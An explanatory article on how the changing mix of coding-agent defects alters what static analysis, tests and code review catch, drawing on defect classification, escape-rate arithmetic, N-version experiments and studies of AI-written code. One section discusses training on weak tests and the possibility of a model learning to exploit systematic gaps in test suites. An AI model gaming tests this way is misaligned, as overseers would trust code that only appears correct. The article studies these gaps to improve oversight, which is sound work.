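# How the changing mix of coding agent errors affects what tests, review and static analysis catch

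## Kinds of software defect and the checks meant to catch them

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, reads a software project's code, edits its files, runs commands and returns a finished change. The project's repository holds its files and the history of every change to them. Changes usually enter the repository through a pull request, in which the author proposes a change, other people or programs check it, and someone with the authority merges it into the accepted code or rejects it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that a coding agent's change comes with a confident-sounding summary, and that the user must judge whether the code meets the request.

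A defect is a fault that makes code behave differently from what its requester required. Before merging a change, software teams look for defects with static analysis, which inspects the code without running it, with tests, which run it, and with review, in which someone reads the change. These practices developed while people wrote the code. Users of coding agents, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, report that less of the code now fails to run and more of it runs but does the wrong thing. If they are right, the defect mix (the share of all defects that falls into each class) has changed, which raises the question of whether the same checks still work.

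### Missing code and incorrect code

Some defects are wrong lines of code, while others are omissions, such as a missing branch, check or whole feature. The difference matters in pull request review because a reviewer normally sees a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and missing code does not appear there. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates omissions in the code from those in the design and in the requirements, since a programmer can implement a requirement correctly and still leave something out because the requirement was incomplete.

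Omissions were common long before coding agents. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues used the corrections to twelve open-source programs, including the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim, to classify 668 faults found after release. Something was missing in 64.2% of them, something was wrong in 33.1%, and something was superfluous in 2.7%. They suggest that programmers forget things more readily than they add surplus code. But all 668 faults had already got past whatever testing the projects did. Omissions may therefore dominate partly because tests miss them more often, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations.

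The debate about coding agents turns on some narrower classes. In a missing case, the code does not handle an input or situation that it should handle:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

This works until someone passes an empty list, when the program divides by zero and stops.

A wrong assumption is a defect that comes from taking something false for granted about the code, its data or its surroundings:

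```python
def latest_order(orders):
    return orders[-1]
```

The expression `orders[-1]` picks the last item in the list. That item is the latest order only if the list arrives sorted by date.

With misread intent, the code does what the agent meant, but the requester wanted something else. Suppose a shop asks for a function that will "take 20 off" every price in a sale, meaning 20 per cent:

```python
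def sale_price(price):
    return price - 20
```

These classes overlap, since "missing" describes the code while "wrong assumption" and "misread intent" describe how the defect came about. If the agent that wrote `average` assumed no caller would pass an empty list, its missing case came from a wrong assumption. The sale price error also came from a false belief, but one about the request rather than the code or the data, so it counts here as misread intent. Two people can agree on what a correction added and still disagree on what the author was thinking. Writing about human programmers in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) distrusted categories that depend on someone's intuition about where a defect came from. They thought such schemes made "good opinion surveys" but did not measure anything. Counts of wrong assumptions and misread intent are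 open to some of the same criticism.

### What each check compares the code with

Static analysis compares code with rules. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) describes how Pylint, a widely used analyser for Python, does this. Pylint converts the code into a tree of its grammatical structure and searches the tree for patterns that break any of 417 rules. Cotroneo and colleagues kept 350 after dropping those on style. One rule flags variables used before they have a value. Another flags missing timeouts, so static analysis does find omissions that a general rule covers. An analyser that tracks the possible values of variables could also warn that `len(values)` may be zero. But no general rule specifies that a particular shop's 20 means 20 per cent.

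A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but for any other defect someone has to know the right answer. A test can therefore miss a defect because its input doesn't trigger the fault, as when someone tests `latest_order` with sample orders that happen to be in date order, or because its oracle is wrong or too weak. In the sale example, a test with a price of 100 passes because the faulty function subtracts 20 instead of 20 per cent, and both give 80. A test with a price of 50 could expose the fault, since the function returns 30 where the shop wanted 40, but if the agent writes that test as well, it will probably put down 30 as the expected answer.

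Reviewers judge code against their own understanding of the task. A reviewer who runs the shop will spot the mistake in `sale_price` immediately, even if no one has written the intention down as a rule or an expected result. A reviewer who has only the words "take 20 off" knows no more about the intention than the agent did. To judge `latest_order`, a reviewer has to know how the orders arrive, which the two lines don't show.

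### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Chillarege and colleagues developed Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) at IBM to learn about a development process from the defects it produced. ODC classifies each defect by several separate attributes.

The programmer who corrects a defect chooses its type, which records the meaning of the correction. The 1992 version of ODC has eight types. Three cover timing and shared resources, mistakes in packaging and version control, and documentation. The table lists the other five, with Duraes and colleagues' counts from applying ODC to their 668 faults.

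| Defect type | What the correction deals with | Missing | Wrong | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A few lines, such as a variable's initial value | 62 | 70 | 11 |
| Checking | Validation of data and values before use | 113 | 53 | 1 |
| Interface | Interaction with other components, such as the parameters of a call | 11 | 38 | 0 |
| Algorithm | A procedure that needs reimplementing, without a change of design | 222 | 40 | 6 |
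| Function | A significant capability that needs a design change | 21 | 20 | 0 |

The last three columns are a second attribute, the qualifier. Chillarege and colleagues distinguished only between missing and incorrect, as part of the defect type. In a later description of ODC in practice on the software site AgileConnection, the qualifier is a separate attribute, which the person supplying the fix enters when closing the defect. *Contemporary COBOL* (2021), a study of defects in an old business programming language, also includes "extraneous" in its taxonomy. The qualifier is worth recording separately because, in these counts, omissions outnumber wrong code by more than five to one among algorithm faults, while wrong code accounts for the large majority of interface faults. Most of the missing pieces of algorithm were small. In 80 cases, an if-statement was missing along with the lines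 it should have controlled, and in 71, a function call was missing.

A shift in the mix of defect types can indicate which check a team should spend its effort on. Chillarege and colleagues re-examined an IBM component with a difficult history and found that function defects had grown to almost half of the total in the last period of development, when there should have been very few left. They concluded that the design needed another review rather than more intensive testing.

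The third attribute, the trigger, is the condition that allows a defect to surface. It connects a class of defect to a check, because a check catches a defect when it supplies the trigger. Type and qualifier describe the repair, but two defects with identical repairs can surface under very different conditions. For example, two functions might each lack a check on a value. One fails on an empty list, which a tester can easily supply. The other fails only while the system is recovering from a crash, a condition that Chillarege and colleagues give as an example of a trigger. Both are checking defects with the qualifier "missing", but an ordinary test suite will catch the first and almost certainly miss the second.

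Data on what triggers defects has undermined plausible testing plans. Boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what the code allows, were the most common trigger of defects that corrupted main storage in IBM's MVS operating system. Timing triggered only 12.4% of these defects, though IBM's engineers commonly believed it triggered most of them. Their belief favored testing on many hardware configurations, but reading the code with boundaries in mind would find more defects for the same money or less.

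The idea also applies to review, where the trigger is what the reviewer was considering when they found the defect. Chillarege and colleagues matched these triggers to the experience they require. Almost anyone can find a defect by working through the details of a document, but noticing a conflict with another product takes knowledge of that product, and noticing a rare situation that the author never considered takes a lot of experience. In one case, a design review of a product that interacted heavily with others found no interface defects by looking for such conflicts. The reviewers lacked experience across products, and the team held a second review. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* uses the same reasoning to define trigger coverage, a metric for how thoroughly reviews exercise the triggers that belong to each stage.

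Testers usually record a defect's trigger and developers record its type, as in the scheme Tian (2005) describes in *Software Quality Engineering*. Research on AI-written code often has only one of the two. Cotroneo and colleagues assigned ODC types to static analysers' warnings but left out triggers, because nobody had tested or run the code in its original context and any trigger would have been a guess. That was reasonable, but it means their data cover only what rule-based tools report, and we cannot tell from them which of the defects a test or a reviewer would have caught.

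### Scoring a check

The catch rate of a check, also called recall, is the share of defects that it finds. Guo and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, alongside the error that a strict reviewer is prone to:

$$\text{catch} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{defect}), \qquad \text{over-rejection} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{acceptable})$$

Over-rejection is the share of acceptable changes that a reviewer rejects. The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because a reviewer who rejects every change catches every defect. Precision is the share of a check's reports that are correct, and measuring it requires a stated standard for what counts as correct. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and enters the accepted code.

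If 40 of 100 pull requests are defective, and a reviewer rejects 30 of those 40 along with 15 of the 60 sound ones, the catch rate is 0.75, over-rejection is 0.25, and precision is 30 out of 45, or 0.67. The other ten defective changes escape unless another check stops them. If the author then improves so that only 20 of the 100 are defective, a reviewer with the same catch and over-rejection rates rejects 15 defective changes and 20 sound ones. Precision falls to 0.43, which means more than half of the rejections are now mistakes.

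Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people or weaker AI systems reliably judge the work of stronger ones. A coding agent that writes better code than its reviewer could is a practical example of the problem. Its defects may be rarer, and the reviewer may lack the knowledge to find them.

### One defect through every check

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has an `isnull` lookup that selects database records by whether a field is empty. The lookup takes `True` or `False`, but it used to accept other values too, which caused a bug in one developer's code. In *Desired behaviour when passing a non boolean*, that developer, Ericson (2019), asked Django's contributors whether such values should raise an error or simply count as true or false. The first reply favoured letting them count. In the ticket that followed, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean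 value*, Ericson explained that simple queries worked but some queries that joined several tables went wrong silently. Mariusz Felisiak, who was handling the ticket, first closed it without a change and later agreed that Django should refuse non-Boolean values.

Guo and colleagues show what happened when a coding agent received this task. The agent found the correct place in the code and added a guard and a test. Here is the condition in its guard, followed by the condition that Felisiak had proposed on the ticket:

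```python
self.rhs not in (True, False)     # the agent
not isinstance(self.rhs, bool)    # Felisiak
```

`self.rhs` is the value that the user passed. The agent's version reads like a transcription of the requirement to reject any value other than true or false. It rejects the text `'false'`, but Python's `in` looks for an equal item, and in Python 1 equals `True`. *bool and int* (Weatherby, 2023) quotes the language reference, which defines the Boolean type as a subtype of the integer type, with values that behave like 0 and 1 in almost all contexts. So `1 in (True, False)` is true, and Django still accepts the integer 1, and 0 for the same reason. Felisiak's condition checks the type of the value, and 1 is not of type `bool`.

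Static analysis would probably miss this defect because the line is valid Python, every name in it exists, and comparing a value with a list of permitted values is ordinary practice. Someone could write a rule against this construction, but only after learning of the problem.

Django's existing tests did not help either because, according to the ticket, non-Boolean values were untested. The agent's own test covered the requested behaviour as the agent understood it. A test that supplied `'false'` and expected an error would pass and look like good evidence for the patch, but the official test for the task still failed.

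A reviewer sees a guard in the right place, worded almost like the request, with a test beside it. To catch the defect, the reviewer has to remember that `1 == True` in Python and think of a user who passes 1. ODC classifies this as the "rare situation" trigger, which takes the most experience of any review trigger.

Even the classification of this defect is debatable, although its type is clearly checking. Guo and colleagues label it an omission because the code fails to reject a case it should, but the fix replaces one condition with another, so a classifier following Duraes and colleagues could equally record a wrong logical expression. The defect probably stems from the wrong assumption that no other value equals `True` or `False`. The trigger is less debatable. A test that passes `isnull=1` and checks that Django rejects it exposes the defect at once, and a tester who routinely tries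 almost valid values would find it quickly. While planning the change, Felisiak had written on the ticket that he could imagine many people were using 1 and 0 instead of Booleans.

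## How the mix of defects determines the share caught

A project that runs static analysis, tests and review on every pull request still catches some classes of defect far more often than others. All three checks can catch a misspelled variable name, but only one may catch a misreading of the instruction "take 20 off". The share of defects caught therefore depends on the mix of defects as well as on the checks, and it can fall even if the checks stay the same.

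### The escape formula

Let $w_k$ be the share of defects that belong to class $k$, and $d_{jk}$ the probability that check $j$ catches a defect of that class. A defect escapes only if every check misses it. Suppose for now that the checks miss independently within each class, so that knowing the tests had missed a particular missing case would not change anyone's estimate of the reviewer's chances. The probabilities of a miss then multiply, and adding up the classes gives

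$$\text{escaped share} = \sum_k w_k \prod_j (1 - d_{jk})$$

The catch rates in the table below are invented. A local fault here means an error visible in the faulty line or close by, such as an undefined name or a reversed comparison.

| Class | Static analysis | Tests | Review | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fault | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Missing case | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4655 |
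| Misread intent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

The last column multiplies the three probabilities of a miss, which for local faults is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04. If an author's defects are 70% local faults, 20% missing cases and 10% misread intent, the escaped share is

$$0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.4655 + 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.184$$

and the checks catch 82%. If the mix is 20%, 45% and 35%, the same sum comes to 0.438 and the checks catch only 56%, although the analyser, the tests and the reviewers are the same.

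Escaped defects have a mix of their own. Writing $m_k$ for the last column of the table,

$$\text{share of class } k \text{ among escaped defects} = \frac{w_k m_k}{\sum_i w_i m_i}$$

With the 70/20/10 mix, local faults make up only 15% of the defects that escape, while missing cases make up 51% and misread intent 34%. Someone who studied only user-reported bugs would conclude that this author's mistakes are mostly missing cases, when most are local faults. Duraes and colleagues' count of omissions may be distorted in the same way.

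### Catch rate and harm

A lower catch rate does not by itself mean more harm, because the number of defects matters too. Here are three authors whose work goes through the same checks, with the same invented rates:

| Local faults | Missing cases | Misread intent | Total | Catch rate | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 82% | 18.4 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 50 | 56% | 21.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 15.8 |

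More defects reach the accepted code from the author with 50 than from the author with 100, because missing cases and misread intent have grown in number as well as in share. With that mix, the total would have to fall to about 42 to bring escapes back to 18.4. The author with 35 defects has improved only at avoiding local faults. The catch rate is 55%, slightly lower than for the author with 50, but fewer defects escape than from either of the other authors.

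If users find that an agent's remaining errors are subtler, either kind of improvement could be the reason. Telling the two apart requires counting the defects that escape in a fixed amount of work, because the shares look almost the same in both cases.

Even the number of defects that escape is only a rough measure of harm. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes finding faults from improving reliability. Some faults cause failures all the time and others almost never, so a check that mostly finds rarely triggered faults can find many of them and still do little to improve reliability for users.

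### Why tests remove the errors they can see

Coding agents can run a project's tests while they work and correct what fails before they return a change. Suppose the author with 100 defects is an agent that corrects every defect the tests catch and adds no new ones. That leaves 14 of its 70 local faults, 14 of its 20 missing cases and 9 of its 10 cases of misread intent, so the mix that reaches the team changes from 70/20/10 to about 38/38/24. When the team runs the same tests, they find nothing, and static analysis and review catch about half of the remaining 37 defects. But 18.4 defects still escape, as before, because the tests caught the same defects earlier. Some of the shift that users report could therefore occur even if models are prone to the same errors as before.

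Training may also change those errors. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When the reward depends on passing a set of tests, an attempt loses its reward only for errors that the tests catch. Training should therefore first remove the errors that tests can catch, and remove others only to the extent that they share a cause with those. Developers who choose models by their scores on test-based benchmarks also favor models that make fewer of the errors that tests can catch.

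Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the use of weak tests in training by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks in two ways. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of roughly 100 generated tests per task. Of the solutions rewarded for passing the original tests, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Some of these solutions failed only because the larger set had faults of its own. Zhang audited all 2,821 failures and judged 47.57% to be wrong.

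These solutions persisted because the training method scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, and a wrong program that passes the weak tests receives the same reward as a correct one. In 11.9% of the groups where any attempt passed, all the passing attempts failed the larger test set, so only wrong programs were rewarded. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang concluded that training with weak tests had left existing errors uncorrected rather than introducing new ones.

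The experiment supports the claim that training leaves in place the defects that the tests don't detect. It is much weaker evidence that better tests produce a better model, because both versions improved on tasks outside the training set and the one trained with the larger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. Training lasted only 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

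Longer training could also make the problem worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic checking error but not a random one. A gap in a test suite is systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang looked for growth in rewarded errors, which would have suggested that the model was learning to use the gap, but found none.

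### When checks miss the same defects

The escape formula assumes that the checks miss defects independently within each class, but their misses are still correlated across all defects. With the 70/20/10 mix, static analysis misses 57% of all defects, tests miss 37% and review misses 56%. Multiplying these averages gives an escaped share of 11.8%, while the formula gives 18.4%. The product is too low because all three checks do better on local faults than on the other classes, so a defect that gets past one check is probably of a kind that will get past the next.

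Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general reason while studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote among the versions decides each output. They let $\theta(x)$ stand for the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. Two programmers who never communicate both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

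$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the square of the average failure probability. The added variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

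Even an effect this small matters a great deal when a system has to be extremely reliable. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they chose a plausible distribution for illustration. With that distribution, it took 17 versions to reduce the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the same mathematics to checks on a single program. If $\theta_A(i)$ is the probability that check $A$ misses fault $i$, then checks $A$ and $B$ both miss a randomly chosen fault with probability

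$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

When a team applies one check twice, the covariance becomes a variance, so the repeated check catches fewer faults than independence predicts unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two different checks can catch fewer or more faults than independence predicts, depending on whether the faults that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

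If two reviewers each catch 30 of 100 missing cases (again, the figures are invented) and miss independently, the second catches 30% of the 70 that the first leaves, or 21, and together they catch 51. But if 60 of the 100 depend on knowledge that neither reviewer has, and each reviewer independently finds any one of the other 40 with probability 0.75, each still catches 30 on average, but together they catch only 37.5. The second review then adds 7.5 defects instead of 21. A second reviewer with the same 30% catch rate but different knowledge, who caught 30 of the 60 hard cases and none of the others, would bring the total to 60. AI reviewers may overlap in this way, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges gave roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

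Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling programs. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students either to read the code or to test it. For one program, the results imply that one round of reading and one of testing would together miss 19.9% of the faults, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. For the other, they would miss 17.9% rather than the expected 21.7%, because each group did well on several faults that the other found hard.

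The same data show that a change in the mix of faults can reverse which method is better. Four of the 16 faults involved the labels for a train's route over sections of track. Readers missed 70.4% of these and testers 29.2%, whereas on the other 12 faults readers missed 33.3% and testers 54.6%. Overall, reading missed fewer faults than testing, 42.6% against 48.3%. Littlewood and colleagues then imagined a new program in which half of the faults involved routes. With the same rates for each class, reading would miss 51.9% and testing 41.9%, so a team that could use only one method should switch to testing. Four faults are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but such a reversal is possible whenever each method is better at one class of fault.

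For the new mix, they also calculated that two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of faults, slightly less than the 19.4% missed by one round of each method. That result would probably not hold with better data. The calculation treats all faults in a class as equally hard to find, which overstates the benefit of repeating a method. On the original data, it put the share missed by two rounds of testing about six percentage points too low.

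### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its answers with a reference program's.

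Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults would count today as wrong assumptions or missing cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. By contrast, Knight and Leveson describe one fault as unique to a single program: a function that returned no value on one path, which some compilers would catch.

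About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one hypothesis, that compilers and tests tend to remove unusual faults and leave common misconceptions. If so, testing determined which of these human programmers' errors remained, much as it may now do with coding agents' errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

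Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusions were modest. They said that their result might not extend beyond the one small application they had used, and that several versions could still be better than one, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

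Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake appeared across both agents and languages. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees.

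Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, although one program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of that gap. Without it, the mean for single programs would be about 173. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so a group usually either never failed or had almost all the failures that a shared mistake could cause.

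Code and its tests can also share a mistake. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written when the model saw only the task description. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose.

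They also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that its input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, whatever answer the test expected. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, even though they often triggered fewer. The other tests therefore probably missed faults because their expected answers were wrong, not because their inputs were poorly chosen.

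### Limits of logic and limits of measurement

Some of these misses would remain however good the checking was. Suppose a reviewer has only the words "take 20 off" and a function that subtracts 20. The reviewer sees the same thing whether the shop meant 20 per cent or 20 pounds, and so must reject the function with the same probability either way. For requests like this, the catch rate equals the over-rejection rate, so the review provides no information about whether the code is right.

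Therefore, no checker, however capable, can tell that code departs from what was intended without evidence of that intent. A reviewer can get this evidence by asking the shop or by looking at how the code handled last year's sale. The invented catch rates of 0.1 for tests and 0.3 for review assume that testers and reviewers sometimes have such evidence.

A program can also pass every test and still be wrong, unless the tests cover every possible input. A single failure does prove a defect, provided the test's expected result is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies how to train models with checks like these, which can expose some bad solutions but cannot certify good ones.

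Comparing several programs or reviewers fails for another reason. If they all make the same mistake consistently, their answers contain no contradiction to detect, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their method could not have revealed a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program.

The rest of the model has to be measured, including how many cases an agent fails to handle, how many of those a test suite finds, and whether reviewers tend to overlook the same ones. Researchers have measured detection rates for code written by people, but those rates may not carry over to agents, because the defects that agents still produce within a class may be harder to find than the ones they no longer produce. Zhang cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which stronger models made errors that were harder to detect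 in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. If the same is true of code, a better agent lowers the catch rates $d_{jk}$ as well as changing the shares $w_k$, and rates measured on a weaker agent will overstate how well the same checks work on a stronger one.

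## Studies that classify the errors coding agents make

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said in January 2026 that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports him saying that the models' mistakes were no longer simple syntax errors but "subtle conceptual errors" like those a hasty junior developer might make. The first weakness he listed was that models make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking. He added that they don't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies.

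This amounts to claiming that agents' errors have shifted from code that fails to run to code that runs but does the wrong thing, and that wrong assumptions are the most common of the errors that remain. Both claims rest on the experience of one expert who handed most of his work to agents within a few weeks, so the tasks he gave them probably changed along with the models. Many researchers have classified the errors in AI-written code, but every method of finding errors catches some kinds more readily than others, and few studies apply the same classification to both weaker and stronger models.

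### Errors that developers noticed

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, gathered problems that developers blamed on AI tools. They searched public activity on GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (recorded changes to a repository) with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 candidates and kept 230 after removing 485 false matches, 131 that were no longer accessible and 68 duplicates.

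They also read 299 conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub, choosing ones in which ChatGPT apologised or admitted a mistake, and found 453 exchanges about a real error in the code. They then interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers. The commits produced 51 types of issue, the conversations added 25 and the interviews 11, for a total of 87.

Functional correctness was the largest category, with about 39% of all instances. Errors in building, compiling or statically checking the code came second with about 25%, and the rest concerned matters such as maintainability, configuration and documentation. Some of the more frequent types are these:

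| Type of issue | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and type errors | 36 | 42 | 8 |
| Call to a function or attribute that does not exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Incorrect algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Missing case | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Incomplete feature | 10 | 29 | 10 |

The 44 missing cases were often small omissions, such as having no check for an empty value. Incomplete features (49 in the breakdown, 50 in the paper's text) often came from ChatGPT losing track of earlier requests. One developer asked for a `Yield` method and got it, then asked ChatGPT to extend the program to more types of data. The extended version no longer had the `Yield` methods.

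Incorrect algorithms appear 54 times in conversations and seven times in commits. Tufano and colleagues think developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Developers caught the errors in the conversations before accepting the code, whereas the commits that repair AI-written code fix errors that someone had missed. Missing cases are only about twice as frequent in the conversations as in the commits, while incorrect algorithms are almost eight times as frequent. This would be expected if developers easily recognise a wrong approach but easily overlook a missing case. However, the two samples come from different code and tools, so the ratios don't measure how often each kind of error is missed.

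The 87 types describe what was wrong with the code, so they don't include wrong assumptions. But Tufano and colleagues also noted the cause of an issue where it was clear. They attributed 116 issues to the model and 70 to the developer's request, including 43 with incomplete requirements and 24 with ambiguous ones. So in more than a third of the issues with a clear cause, the request left something open and the model filled the gap wrongly. This is the closest the study comes to counting wrong assumptions and misread intent.

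The labels depend a good deal on who assigns them. When two assessors independently labelled the same commit, they shared at least one detailed label in only 44% of cases, although they agreed on a broad category in 65%. They then settled their differences with the help of two colleagues. The counts also depend on which conversations are included. Tufano and colleagues excluded those with more than 19 exchanges, and when they checked 30 of the excluded ones, they found 128 more issues. All 128 fitted the existing types, so the list of types is probably more dependable than the counts.

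The interviews support Karpathy's general impression. Nineteen of the 20 participants said that AI tools produce valid code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading, and three compared the faults with those of junior developers. The counts are much less useful for testing whether the errors have changed, because they pool nearly four years of commits, all made before the improvement Karpathy noticed. The conversations are all with ChatGPT, and the developer typically ran the code and reported the error back. Coding agents can correct many build errors before returning a change, so the 25% share probably overstates how many reach their users.

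### Errors that compilers and analysers can find

Much larger studies detect errors automatically. Cotroneo and colleagues took the descriptions of 507,044 Python and Java functions from GitHub projects, had three models write a function from each description, and ran Pylint on the Python and a similar analyser, PMD, on the Java. The ChatGPT model they used was a version of GPT-3.5 from April 2023. Under 1% of its Python functions were missing or syntactically invalid, compared with 1.3% of the functions written by people. The figure for DeepSeek-Coder, also tested, was 7.3%, but almost all of those were empty answers. Broken syntax was already rare in short, self-contained functions almost three years before Karpathy's remark, so any improvement since then must mostly be in larger changes to whole repositories.

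The rest of their counts are weaker evidence of defects than the totals suggest. In Python, AI-written code mostly triggered warnings about assignment, and human-written code about interfaces. Two rules account for much of this contrast. Qwen's functions alone contained 213,264 unused arguments, which are values that a function accepts and then ignores. Of the 429,247 warnings on human-written code, 202,259 concerned access to parts of an object that are private by convention. Programmers often access these parts on purpose, and neither practice in itself makes a function return a wrong result.

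An unused argument can be a sign that something was left out, as when a function accepts a discount and never applies it. But Pylint and PMD analyse only the code, not the request, so they can't determine whether the requester wanted the discount applied. A study that relies on them will therefore count no cases of misread intent, even if there are many.

More capable models still trigger such warnings. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extends the same work to C and to 787,562 functions. The researchers also gave 600 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, and the analysers reported defects in its code for about two thirds of them. They had picked these tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so two thirds is not a general rate.

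Compiler errors and crashes also reveal only some of the mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 failed solutions to programming-contest problems, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 failed while running. It leaves out solutions that ran but gave a wrong answer, because judging those requires reasoning about what the program should do. The collection therefore contains only conspicuous errors, most of them from small or older models.

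*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since extended to June 2026, reviews 126 studies. Functional bugs appear in 83% of the studies and syntax bugs in 48%. These are shares of studies, not bugs, so a paper that found one syntax error counts as much as one that found thousands. GPT models, many of them old, feature in 85% of the studies, and Claude in fewer than a tenth.

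In a survey described by Gao and colleagues, 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to fix, and misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose. This also bears on Karpathy's claim, because people may well remember errors that took an afternoon to fix better than ones that took a minute. When an agent repairs its own syntax errors, the user spends no time on them and is left with an impression of the errors that always took the longest.

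### How agents fail on repository tasks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problem reports from Python projects. An agent receives a report and the repository and must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, which the benchmark checks with tests the agent has not seen. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Fujitsu on a fairly small open model with 27 billion parameters. The agent solved 374 of the 500 tasks. Of the 126 it did not solve, 115 (91%) were wrong fixes, in which the patch could be applied to the repository but did not make the required tests pass. Six patches broke something that had worked before, and records were missing for the other five.

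Bahrami and colleagues conclude that the agent's remaining problem is the meaning of its code, not the format of its edits, because 494 of its 495 patches applied cleanly. This only partly supports the first half of Karpathy's claim. A patch applies cleanly if the lines it refers to match those in the files, even if it adds a line with a missing bracket. Such an error would count as a wrong fix. It would also be unlikely to appear in a submitted patch, because the system made eight attempts at each task, ran each attempt's tests against the other attempts' patches, and submitted the patch that did best. "Wrong fix" is also a very broad label, which covers missing cases, wrong assumptions and misread intent.

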